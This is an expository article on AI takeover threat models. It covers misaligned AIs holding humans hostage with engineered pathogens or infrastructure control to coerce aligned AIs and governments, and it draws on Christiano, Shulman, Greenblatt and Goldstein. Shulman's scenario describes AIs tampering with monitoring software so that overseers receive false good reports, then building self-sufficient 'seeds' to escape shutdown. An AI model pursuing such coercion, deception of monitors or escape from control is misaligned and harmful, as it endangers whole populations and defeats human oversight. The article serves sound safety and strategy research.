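# Humans as hostages in conflicts between AI systems

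## What it means for an AI to hold humans hostage

Writers on AI risk sometimes describe humans as hostages when an AI system that could harm people uses that power to get something from another party that wants them unharmed. The other party may be a government, some other group of humans, or a second AI. The subject belongs to the study of AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems seize power from the people who built them, and most writers who raise it give it only a few sentences. An AI that is indifferent to people may kill them as a side effect of whatever it is doing. If another party would make concessions to keep them alive, the AI gains a reason to spare them but also to keep them in danger.

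Suppose that a misaligned AI has taken control of a region with ten million inhabitants. It runs the power grid, the water supply and the armed drones over the streets, and it could kill everyone there within a day. An aligned AI, working for people elsewhere, has about three times as much computing power, meaning the chips and data centres that AI systems run on. The misaligned AI threatens to kill the people in the region unless the aligned AI hands over a tenth of its computing power. No AI system governs territory today. In this example, the party that makes the threat is the holder, and the party that receives it is the target.

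An AI is aligned, as the term is used here, if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and misaligned if it does not. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave this definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another framing, based on results, in which a model is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". An AI that obeys a murderous owner is aligned under Christiano's definition but misaligned under the results-based one.

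It matters who controls an AI that holds hostages. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses "misaligned" only for AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. If a militia had stolen the AI in the example and were directing it, the ten million would be in just as much danger, but the militia would be the holder, and people have long experience of bargaining with militias. In the example, the holder is the AI itself, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and does not value human lives for their own sake.

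The example also assumes a multipolar scenario, in which several AI systems or groups hold real power and none can overrule the rest. The alternative is that one of them gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get what it wants without bargaining. It is unclear which of these a future with advanced AI would look like, and forecasters have gone back and forth on it. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, had one American company dominating the race. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives the leader two strong competitors, each only a month behind. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), think it plausible that rogue superintelligences and human-controlled ones could exist side by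 side, which is more or less the world of the example.

### Four conditions

The holder's message works as a threat only because the holder can harm the people in the region, someone with power cares what happens to them, that party has something the holder wants, and the holder cannot simply take it. If any one of these four conditions fails, the threat goes away, but the fate of the ten million depends greatly on which one.

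The ten million are safe from being held hostage if the holder cannot harm them, perhaps because they can walk out of the region or because the aligned AI can disable every drone in the minute after the first shot. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a related case, in which a superintelligence that wants to acquire things could prey on the humans under it. He argues that when the humans can flee to a rival, competition between superintelligences creates a market that tempers predation. When a monopolist has trapped them, its stake in what they produce still restrains it. But the ten million may produce nothing the holder can use, in which case that stake would not protect them. They are valuable to the holder only because the aligned AI cares about them. An open border would protect them whether or not they produce anything useful.

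Defence looks harder than escape. Bengio and colleagues warn that friendly superintelligences may not protect people from rogue ones, because some attacks heavily favour the attacker. Their example is an AI that secretly prepares a lethal, contagious virus and then releases it. They write that even with help from friendly AIs, societies would need months or years to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. The slowest steps may be clinical trials and manufacturing, where extra intelligence helps least. So the aligned AI's three-to-one lead in computing power may do little for the people in the region. They could all die on the first day, even if the aligned AI went on to win a long war against the holder.

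If a second indifferent AI replaces the aligned one, the holder's threat no longer works, because nobody with power cares about the inhabitants. Plenty of people may still love them, but the holder gains nothing by threatening people who have nothing to offer. The inhabitants also lose any protection they had from being useful as hostages. Greenblatt writes that if AIs had effectively all the power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the living world apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt also points out that an outside incentive could exist even after a complete takeover, because some other powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, might compensate the AI for sparing people. Whether such a payment is extortion or closer to a sale depends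 on what the AI would have done had nobody offered or demanded anything.

The target may also care deeply about the hostages but have nothing the holder wants. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether humans and AI could go on depending on each other, concludes that only those who control what an AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage over it. It recommends that humans track how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and electricity, still requires people. The same test applies to ransoms. If the holder could quickly build its own chip factories, a tenth of the aligned AI's computing power might not be worth risking a war. Once AI systems can supply all their own needs, human groups in particular would have little left to offer.

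They might still be able to comply by holding back. A holder can ask for restraint instead of goods, for example by demanding that the target leave it alone, call off an attack or stop interfering with a construction project. Strategists call a threat meant to stop an action deterrence, and one meant to force an action compellence. The message in the example is compellence. If the holder had written "attack me and they die", that would have been deterrence, and a target with no computing power could have complied, provided that it was able to attack in the first place.

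Last, the holder might be able to take what it wants. If the numbers in the example were reversed, the holder would have far more computing power than the aligned AI and could easily seize the rest. It would then have a decisive advantage and no reason to send messages. The safety of the people in the region would depend on whether the holder had some reason of its own to leave them alone, as it does when nobody powerful cares about them.

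Hostage-taking can help an AI that is powerful but that humans could still destroy. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman describes AIs that have hacked the servers they run on, so they are unsupervised and have enormous capacity to think and plan. Humans could still physically destroy the servers until the AIs either have infrastructure that can survive without humans or control human society. In the meantime, a threat to kill most of the population would hold off many countermeasures. A forum post, *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, describes a similar sequence, in which an AI first uses mass blackmail to create room to survive and then gathers resources.

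The period of danger from threats would therefore run from the point at which an AI can kill on a large scale to the point at which it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. That might take weeks if one system pulls ahead quickly, or the period might last indefinitely if several systems keep pace with one another. Threats are not the only danger at that stage. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, since it would find it harder to be confident of success without doing so. An AI that holds ten million hostages but is in a weak position therefore has a reason to keep them alive and possibly also a reason to kill them.

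### Who would be asked to pay

The target in the example is an aligned AI, which is the most natural target because caring about people is close to the purpose of alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that an aligned AI might have saving humans from harm as one of its final goals, something it wants for its own sake. A holder that knows this can exploit it by threatening hostages. But the aligned AI uses its computing power to protect and serve the rest of the people it works for, so the tenth it gives up might have saved somebody else, and the holder will be stronger afterwards. The aligned AI has to weigh the risk to the hostages against the risk to everyone else it protects.

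An AI that is aligned in Christiano's sense tries to do what its own principals want, and here its principals live elsewhere. If they are a company or a state with little interest in the region, their AI may be perfectly aligned and still be a poor target for a hostage threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes the general point that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. It also lists coercion and extortion among the conflicts that advanced AI could bring. Its examples are threats against humans directly, such as exposing private information, and threats against AI systems that act for humans, such as hacking a system to limit its resources. The hostage case combines the two, since the AI receives the threat and the humans would suffer the harm.

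A government, or some smaller human faction, is a different sort of target from an aligned AI. If the ten million hostages live inside a government's borders, it cares about them as its own citizens, and perhaps a good deal less about ten million foreigners. Its bargaining power is mostly physical, since it controls data centres, power stations and territory, and could bomb the holder's servers. Shulman asks whether a government would destroy the server farms once the AI has shown that it can kill the overwhelming majority of that government's citizens and everyone else's. Government officials are also within reach of the threat themselves, and would like to stay alive and in office. An aligned AI need not have either worry, since it can keep copies of itself in many places. A faction may care about even fewer people than a government does, and might see a rival's hostages as the rival's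 problem.

The target might also be a second misaligned AI that cares slightly about people, or one that does not care at all but trades with somebody who does. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive through an AI's industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, so a tiny concern for people might be enough to spare them. He does not expect such a tiny concern to do much to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people helps the AI win. By the same reasoning, a second AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for human survival would make a very small concession to a rival holding hostages, but would not hand over a tenth of its computing power in the middle of a struggle. If several such AIs each cared a little, each might wait for another to make the concession.

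An AI that protects humans only as part of a trade does not care about the hostages themselves. If a human government has promised it energy or land for keeping people safe, it will give up as much as that promise is worth to it to save them, and no more. It could also start taking hostages itself if it sees a rival gain from a ransom. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other, but leaves the detailed analysis to future research.

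### Hostages without captivity

The law defines a hostage more narrowly than this section has so far. Article 1 of *1979 Hostages Conv* (1979), the international convention against hostage-taking, covers anyone who "seizes or detains" a person and threatens to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to compel a third party to do something or refrain from it. The threat and the third party carry over to the AI case, but an AI can hold people hostage in the broader sense without seizing or detaining them.

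An AI can also hold people hostage without controlling the territory they live in. If it had an engineered virus, everyone on Earth would be within its reach, including the people the aligned AI works for. Cities under nuclear threat are already hostages in this sense, but Shulman singles out biological weapons as the weapons of mass destruction that depend least on large amounts of physical equipment, since they need no centrifuges or uranium mines. He says an AI with a pathogen that could kill most humans would be playing at the level of the superpowers, and he speaks of its ability to "hold the world hostage". Computer networks offer a less drastic route. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a misaligned AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems. An AI that controlled a distant country's water supply or hospitals would have hostages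 there without needing drones in the streets.

Much of what helps captives is useless to people who are hostages because they are within range of a weapon. They can't escape by crossing a border, and the target can't rescue them by storming a building. The holder does not have to feed or guard them, and they may not know that anyone is threatening them. A kidnapper who releases captives for money loses his hold on them once they are home, but people within range of a weapon stay within range after the target pays, unless the holder also gives up the weapon. The holder can therefore demand another payment the next month.

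The aligned AI has to decide whether to believe the threat and, if it does, whether to meet the demand. If it refuses, the holder gains nothing obvious by killing ten million people. The holder would lose its only leverage and very likely start a war with an opponent that has three times its computing power. But if the holder never carries out its threats, others will soon stop taking them seriously. If the threat is real, meeting the demand saves the people in the region today, but it also strengthens the holder and invites the next demand.

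## Scenario arguments: threats against an AI that cares about people

How much the aligned AI loses by giving in to the threat depends on what it could have done with the computing power it hands over. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), offers a rough way to estimate this. Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He writes that one might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things humans like, averaged over possible outcomes.

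The hope rests on the assumption that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later how to use the influence, since they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. This does not require spying on the unaligned AI. When Wei Dai, another forum member, questioned this in the comments, Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy.

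The 99% figure follows from a symmetry argument that he credits to Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, the AI is one of 100 players of equal size. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each player can expect an equal share of the future, so the humans together can expect 99%. By the same reasoning, the aligned AI in the earlier example, which has three times the holder's computing power, can expect about three quarters.

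A ransom of a tenth of the aligned AI's computing power is 7.5% of the two sides' total, so the first transfer would move the split from 75–25 to 67.5–32.5. If the hostage holder repeated the demand every month, the fourth transfer would put the holder ahead. This calculation crudely treats computing power as the only resource that counts, but it suggests that a target could lose its whole advantage through a few transfers that each looked small enough to accept.

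Christiano finds the assumption plausible, though he does not claim to have proved it, because an aligned AI can copy most ways of gathering resources exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account. He also thinks the amount there is to win depends mostly on facts about distant stars and hardly at all on what anyone does now. Colonising space a few decades earlier matters little when astronomical events take millions of millennia. He allows one large exception, that people's decisions could cause extinction, and a holder that threatens everyone's lives exploits it.

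### Threats the aligned side cannot copy

Suppose the aligned AI tries to steal the holder's strategy by copying it literally. It threatens to kill ten million people unless the holder gives up a tenth of its computing power. The holder has no reason to care, and carrying out the threat would be a disaster for the aligned AI. A useful copy of the strategy would have to threaten something the holder would hate to lose.

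Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important by far is failing to align AI, but two of the others concern threats. Under the heading of human fragility, he writes that an AI that only cares about paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. These threats would give it leverage because an aligned AI has to keep people alive.

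An aligned AI needs people alive because it cares about them, and perhaps also so that they can work out what they want and tell it what to do. As Christiano puts it, "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only if you have the human in hand. Unlike an AI built to make paperclips, which stores its goal internally, an AI built to serve a person has to protect that person or lose track of its goal. Christiano also notes that an enemy does not need to kill the person whose wishes the AI follows if it can change what that person wants. In a hostage crisis this might not take clever manipulation, because principals within range of the holder's virus may be frightened enough to order their AI to give in to the demands, whatever it thinks of the deal.

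The other passage on threats is about bargaining. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents have no way to do the same. He has no strong view on how severe the problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

He does not explain why the X-agents cannot copy the threat, but some arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose the world is worth 100 points, of which the X-agents hold 99 and the Y-agents hold one, and a destroyed world is worth nothing. If the X-agents give in, they keep 50 points. If they refuse, they keep 99 or lose everything, so giving in is better once the chance that the Y-agents mean the threat passes about one half. If the Y-agents demanded only ten points, giving in would be better once that chance passed about one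 in ten, provided that the Y-agents did not come back for more. Now suppose the X-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the Y-agents hand over half of their point. The X-agents would be risking 99 points to win half a point, whereas the Y-agents risk one point to win 49, so the Y-agents would have good reason to think the X-agents were bluffing.

That calculation does not depend on the majority being kind. A world run almost entirely by paperclip AIs would be just as exposed to a small faction of AIs that wanted staples. The majority is vulnerable because it has more to lose, and because the power to destroy does not grow in proportion to resources, as the symmetry argument requires influence to do. A group with 1% of the world's computing power might have 1% of the world's income and still be able to make a virus that reaches everyone.

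In the comments on the post, Lukas Finnveden separated the two problems. He classed the threat to destroy the world among the failures that arise because real conflicts are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum contest one side's loss is the other's gain, so neither side can gain by making everyone worse off. He put human fragility in a separate category, which covers people wanting things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive. The ten million people in the holder's region fall mostly into that second category. If the holder killed them all, the aligned AI would still have three quarters of the computing power, and by the symmetry argument it would still expect three quarters of the future. The holder's leverage therefore comes almost entirely from the target caring about these particular people.

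The strength of that leverage should therefore depend on how much the target values people alive now relative to its other goals. An aligned AI that considered only the long run, with its trillions of possible future people, might regard ten million deaths as minor compared with losing a tenth of its computing power. Most people would not want an AI that reasoned like that working for them. An AI that respects its principals' ordinary concern for the living is more vulnerable to such threats, as is one whose principals have family in the region. Concern for the present can also reduce humans' influence over the future when nobody makes a threat. If an unaligned AI puts everything into influencing the future while humans put in only a tenth of what they have, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

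### Christiano's remedies

The most extreme remedy Christiano considers for human fragility is to store people, for instance in cold storage, and revive them later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it became necessary, and that it almost certainly won't be. Storage makes more sense as protection against a plague than as a general answer to hostage-taking. The aligned AI could store its own principals somewhere remote and well defended, but the ten million hostages live under the holder's drones, and it couldn't move them without the holder's permission. Stored people could also still be used as hostages, because the aligned AI would want them back.

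His remedy for manipulation is to stop talking to others except in tightly controlled settings. He doubts that people would accept this, since losing contact with one another might bother them more than physically isolating themselves from danger.

His broader answer is that a large coalition of humans would not have to match a minority's strategies, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This is probably the best reply to the plague example. If humans and their AIs hold 99% of the world's resources, they may be able to inspect laboratories, watch for suspicious equipment orders and shut down an unaligned AI long before it has a weapon to threaten anyone with. The reply is weaker if they hold only 75%, and much weaker once the weapon exists, since trying to stop the holder may then get the hostages killed. He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but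 is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least that share, but he was less sure how the world would reach that position. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AIs anyway, and there he would expect unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources. He could see the 99% case arising if people had mostly solved alignment, AI improved gradually in many hands, and somebody still built an unaligned AI by accident or out of malice. Hostage threats against an aligned AI require a balance of power between these two cases, with the hostage-taker strong enough to survive and the aligned AI strong enough to be worth threatening.

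Commenters also discussed agents whose threats would be hard to deter. Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Others would readily believe such an AI's threats, but they would have little reason to meet its demands, because it would want to kill the hostages anyway.

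### What a misaligned AI has to lose

An opponent could in principle threaten anything an AI wants, including a paperclip AI's paperclips. An aligned AI's greater vulnerability seems to come from features of human life that the paperclip AI's goals happen not to share, rather than from caring about people in itself. People are fragile and hard to move, nobody can make a backup of them, and everyone knows that they matter to an aligned AI.

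The paperclip AI's resources are probably its most exposed possessions. Christiano says the asymmetry may go the other way, because values implemented in machines rely on a lot of complex infrastructure, which could be more of a liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. This could matter a great deal early on, since some people would survive without electricity but a data centre cannot run without it. The aligned AI in the example could threaten to bomb the paperclip AI's power stations, and it would have a good chance of succeeding. But the same stations keep the water running for ten million people, so the paperclip AI protects its machines by keeping them among its hostages.

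Threats against resources have another drawback. The aligned AI would like to weaken the holder anyway, so the holder will easily believe that the aligned AI might bomb the data centres, but will find it harder to believe that the aligned AI would leave them alone after getting its way. A threat gives the holder a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. By contrast, the holder would gain little directly from killing the ten million, so its promise to spare them is easier to believe, at least for now.

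For most goals an AI might have, its own copies would make poor hostages, though they look like the nearest equivalent. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI systems. An AI that wants paperclips has no particular reason to mind losing one copy out of a thousand, as long as the rest go on making paperclips. Losing every copy would be a catastrophe for it, but an opponent that destroyed them all would effectively have won the war. If training had left the AI strongly attached to the survival of each copy, or of one particular copy, an opponent who captured a server running such a copy could bargain over it much as a kidnapper does.

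That leaves threatening the holder's goal itself. The aligned AI could threaten to melt down paperclips, but the holder may have hardly any yet, because nearly everything it wants lies in the future. Threatening to make no paperclips with its own three quarters of the universe would achieve nothing, since the aligned AI never meant to make any. It could offer to make some, but that would be a trade, not a threat. A misaligned AI that wants to prevent something is easier to threaten, because an opponent can threaten to produce it. In either case, the aligned AI would first have to find out what the holder wants, which a careful holder would keep secret, while humans cannot hide that they want to live.

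An aligned AI may also be unwilling to make some threats. Bombing a data centre looks like an ordinary act of war, but threatening the holder's water supply would threaten the hostages. Christiano observes that an agent without scruples about how it gathers resources could pull ahead of one with scruples, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. Wei Dai suggested in the comments that an unaligned AI might deliberately use strategies involving suffering so that nobody with a conscience could copy them. His examples were programs that suffer and "mindcrime", which is harm done to minds inside a computer. Christiano replied that it was unclear whether this was possible.

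If digital minds can suffer, a hostage-taker might not need to capture anybody. It could create suffering minds on its own servers and offer to stop in exchange for concessions. An aligned AI that cared about all minds would be more vulnerable to this threat than one that cared only about biological humans. How much an aligned AI ought to care about digital minds is a hard question even without hostages, and vulnerability to threats would be an unpleasant reason to care less.

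The argument that caring about people is a weakness is therefore strongest when the threat is to lives and the AI making it keeps its goals secret, runs as many copies and no longer depends on a vulnerable power supply. The weakness is smaller if the aligned AI can credibly threaten something in return, and it may disappear if the aligned AI is known to refuse such demands on principle.

### Coercion between AI systems

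Work from 2025 and 2026 directly about one AI holding people hostage against another is hard to find. Hammond and colleagues come close in two short passages on coercion and extortion, though neither discusses human hostages. The first concerns "less extreme settings" than war, and one of its examples is hacking an AI system that works for people.

The hacking example is less one-sided than a threat to lives. If the holder breaks into the aligned AI's data centres and threatens to shut down a third of them, the aligned AI could lose computing power it needs to protect people. But the holder needs computing power too, so the aligned AI can make the same threat back. Strategy-stealing still works fairly well against this kind of coercion, as long as both sides are about equally good at attack and defence. Hammond and colleagues worry that this condition may not hold, because AI could get better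 at cyberattacks, including attacks on other AI systems, without getting correspondingly better at defence. Such extortion would then become easier and more widespread, and perhaps harder to detect.

Hammond and colleagues recommend designing AI systems that neither use coercive tactics nor give in to them. For hostage threats, those two aims may conflict. An AI that can never make a threat is less dangerous to others, but it may also be an easier target, because a hostage-taker knows that it will not threaten anything in return. They acknowledge something like this in a footnote, where they write that commitments could be used to make threats or to defend against them, and give refusing to negotiate with terrorists as an example of a defence.

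Hammond and colleagues return to extortion in a section on commitment, which they define as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or leaves one worse off. AI systems may be unusually good at this. An AI could win trust by committing to erase private information, which a person cannot do reliably, but the same ability would make its threats more believable. They expect that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if the weapons' owners can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands.

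Another of their examples is ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack works better if the hacker can commit to giving the data back. A holder that keeps its weapons after the target gives in has the same problem, because the target expects another demand. If the holder could commit to never making one, the target would be much more tempted to meet the first demand.

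A holder without such a device would have to rely on its reputation. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent could build a reputation for carrying out threats even at a loss to itself, but it would have to absorb those losses and escape punishment afterwards, which they think may make the strategy less viable in many cases. A holder facing an opponent with three times its computing power might well be stopped after its first killing.

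## Scenario arguments: threats against governments and human factions

An AI that holds people hostage to influence a government may want above all to keep its servers from being bombed. In his June 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman discussed how an AI might threaten people's lives to prevent such an attack.

Shulman's scenario starts well before anyone makes a threat. AIs hack the computers running the software that corrects their behaviour, limits what they can do online and checks their internals for signs of lying. They can then tamper with that software while the people in charge keep getting good reports. Patient AIs may never need hostages, because people would keep building robots and automated weapons with their help until the army stopped obeying orders. Shulman gives two reasons why some AIs might take hostages rather than wait. They might expect a newer generation of AIs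 to replace them, and waiting gives people more time to find them out.

### Bargaining like a nuclear power

The weapon in Shulman's scenario is the engineered pathogen described earlier. The Soviet Union had about 50,000 people in its bioweapons programme and, he says, did not get very far with the technology of the day. He expects AIs with far better science to do much more. Governments would have to negotiate with such an AI as they do with a nuclear-armed state, rather than treat it as a criminal.

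The AI would first demand that governments not interfere while it built robots and factories that could keep running without people. In return, it would promise to treat humanity well. Shulman says that the promise might be true, but that people would find it hard to tell.

Patel objected that a government should recognize that the AI only wants time to finish taking over, and that it would be better to let most of the population die than to lose all power to the AI. Shulman replied that the government would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future in which it might catch up with the AI, or the AI might keep its word. He suggested that few people in that position would want to "die for sure right now".

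Patel's argument works if the government is sure that the AI intends to kill or enslave everyone later, because a free remnant of humanity would then be better than nothing. But the government would not be sure. Shulman's reply also assumes that an attack on the servers means certain death. If the government thought it had a good chance of destroying every server before the AI could use its weapon, some governments might take the gamble.

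The AI could make refusal look worse by carrying out its threat selectively. Shulman describes an AI that develops countermeasures to a disease that kills after a delay, releases the disease, and saves only those who surrender. Everyone could watch the others die. Each government would then have to worry about whether others were surrendering, since holding out is much harder once its neighbours have given in. Patel suggested a gentler demonstration, an agent that turns everybody blue. That would show what the AI could do without killing anyone and give governments less reason to retaliate.

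### Offers, rivals and leaders

Shulman's AI could also trade with governments. If the great powers distrust one another, countries that have fallen behind in AI may be willing to give up a lot for the most advanced systems, and an AI that controls its own servers can offer itself. It might ask a government for control of land, workers and server farms, and provide technology in return. Shulman's examples of governments that might accept, in a world where the United States and its allies lead, are North Korea, China and Russia. Some of the technology could bring benefits that the government can check at once, which would leave less room for doubt than a promise of good treatment. Each government would also know that if it refused, another might accept.

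Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he acknowledged that the AI could pretend to be a human group. Shulman thought the AI could plausibly argue that it never elected the officials who claim authority over it, that it has nothing against people, and that keeping them alive would take few of its resources. If Greenblatt's estimate of those resources is right, the last claim would be true, which would make the offer more persuasive.

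Threats against individual leaders could add to the pressure. An AI that had broken into enough computer networks might know where a president was at all times, and it could hire assassins. A leader who might have risked a war for the nation's sake would also have to risk being killed that same day. The leader would be both the hostage and the person deciding whether to give in, which could make it harder to bargain well.

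Shulman compares the scenario to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, which small Spanish forces overthrew mostly with local allies who hated their rulers and later became subjects themselves. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which sided with one Indian kingdom against another until it controlled the subcontinent. These cases show that a faction may join a dangerous outsider to beat a familiar enemy. They are weaker evidence about what governments would do now, because today's governments, unlike the Aztecs' neighbours, know how those alliances ended.

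The AI might not need many allies. Shulman expects that better use of sensor data would make an ally's weapons far more accurate, and might reveal hidden nuclear submarines and truck-mounted missiles. An ally with that help could soon become too dangerous to attack, and the AI would be under its protection. The AI's enemies could threaten the ally's cities, but the AI would not care about the people in them.

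### Why mutual destruction may not deter an AI

Nuclear states restrain each other partly because each would lose its own cities in a war. Shulman doubts that the same fear would restrain a rogue AI. Training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so he thinks it is unlikely to leave the AI much attached to any one of them, which makes copies poor hostages. The AI would need only some copies to survive, along with the means to rebuild an industrial civilisation. Patel compared this to ants, whose workers readily die to save the queen.

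The AI would rebuild from a remote facility that Shulman calls a seed. It would need tools that can make further tools, including those for making computer chips, which today depend on enormous supply chains. Dense digital storage could hold the necessary knowledge. The manufacturing equipment could be much less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it was flexible and made parts faster than they wore out. The facility would have to be very large unless the AI first invented technology that allowed a smaller one.

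Until the AI has a seed, a government would have some reason to doubt a threat to kill most people, because the dead would include the workers who supply the AI's electricity and spare parts. Once the AI has a seed, the threat is much easier to believe, though the AI also needs less from people. In Shulman's account, nothing would then stop it from using weapons of mass destruction on everything outside its seeds.

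Having several strong rivals might make an AI slightly less willing to fight a ruinous war with humans. Shulman compares disunited AI factions to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one neighbour may die, and even if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors, so both fighters may end up worse off than the lions that stayed out. An AI would have less reason to hold back if its rivals were weak or would suffer just as much from the war.

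### Goldstein's bargaining model

If war would be so destructive, the AI and the government should be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks why they might fail to, even if both reason well. He uses a standard model from political science in which two sides bargain over a pot of resources. Either side can start a war, and the winner takes whatever resources the war doesn't destroy.

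If the AI has a 30% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 24% of the pot to the AI (0.3 × 0.8) and 56% to humans (0.7 × 0.8). Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 24% and 44% is better for both than fighting. This range is 20 percentage points wide because the war would destroy 20% of the pot.

The model assumes that both sides lose the same proportion in a war, but hostages would increase the human side's loss. If the war killed most people, so that humans valued winning at only a tenth of the pot, fighting would be worth 7% of the pot to them. They would do better accepting any deal that left them more than that, so the AI could ask for up to 93%. Hostages therefore make a deal easier to find but worse for people.

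Humans and an AI may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. In the earlier example, where war destroys a fifth of the pot, suppose the AI thinks its chance of winning is 60% while humans think theirs is 70%. The AI will want at least 48% of the pot and humans at least 56%, which add up to more than 100%. Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually likely. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of military victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. People who think of AIs as docile tools might rate their own chance at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. Both sides would also have reason to bluff, and a government could not easily tell whether a weapon the AI claimed to have was real.

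A second difficulty is that power shifts over time. Humans can expect the AI to grow stronger, so it could demand more later, whatever it agrees to now. A side that expects to weaken may prefer to fight while it can still win. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Following the political scientist James Fearon, he thinks rational parties can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, and that sudden ones are more dangerous. AI progress might cause sudden shifts, for example if AI systems quickly improved themselves.

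Goldstein thinks deals are especially hard to reach when the deal itself shifts power. If two countries are fighting over high ground, the one that gives it up will be weaker in the next dispute. He applies this to an AI's right to improve itself and to an off-switch. Shulman's opening demand seems to be another case. By letting the AI build its robots, the government gains time but loses its threat to the servers, which was the reason the AI was bargaining. Patel's objection is much stronger in this form, because even if the AI intended to keep its promise today, people could not hold it to that promise after the robots were finished.

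Goldstein also argues that the two sides may not find a natural place to stop a war once it starts. In his game, each side chooses limited or total war. Both get 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that limits it alone gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, limiting the war is worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies come to expect restraint from each other by relying on conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the refusal to use nuclear weapons. Each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own.

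An AI may have no civilians, so humans would have no hostages to hold in return. Its data centres may also stand inside human cities, so a government could not attack them without killing its own people, even if the AI had never threatened anyone. Goldstein mentions an old proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish a price list for acts of war, which in this case might match each human city with a computing cluster. That would give the AI something to lose, although losing the cluster would matter less to an AI with a seed.

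*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* concludes, even more pessimistically than Goldstein, that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because humans who understood this would try to shut it down first. In the model, a takeover always succeeds, and the AI compares the value of fighting with the value of obeying. In the worked example, humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down at each step, and the AI values each step 1% less than the one before. Obeying is then worth about 50 steps of reward and taking over about 99, so the AI fights unless it would lose about 49 steps of reward by doing so.

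If the chance of shutdown in that example fell to zero, obeying would be worth 100 steps and taking over at most 99, so the AI would have no reason to fight. Peace is therefore possible even in this model if humans promise never to switch the AI off and the AI can rely on that promise. The AI probably could not rely on it, for much the same reason that humans could not rely on the AI's promises.

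### When governments hold the hostages

A government with an obedient AI could also use it to threaten another country's population, and a smaller faction might try the same. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might undermine nuclear deterrence and destroy its rivals. Their examples include missile defences and cyberweapons.

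Missile defences, or a system that could find the other side's submarines, would protect one side's cities from nuclear attack. That side could then make demands that the other could not answer in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging a rival's system or stealing it. This is Goldstein's problem of shifting power, applied to conflict between human governments.

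His problem with limits should be less serious between governments, because both have cities and civilians to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American generals who have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That warning may deter a government, but it would do little against an AI with no country of its own, and perhaps not much more against a militia with no valuable targets to bomb.

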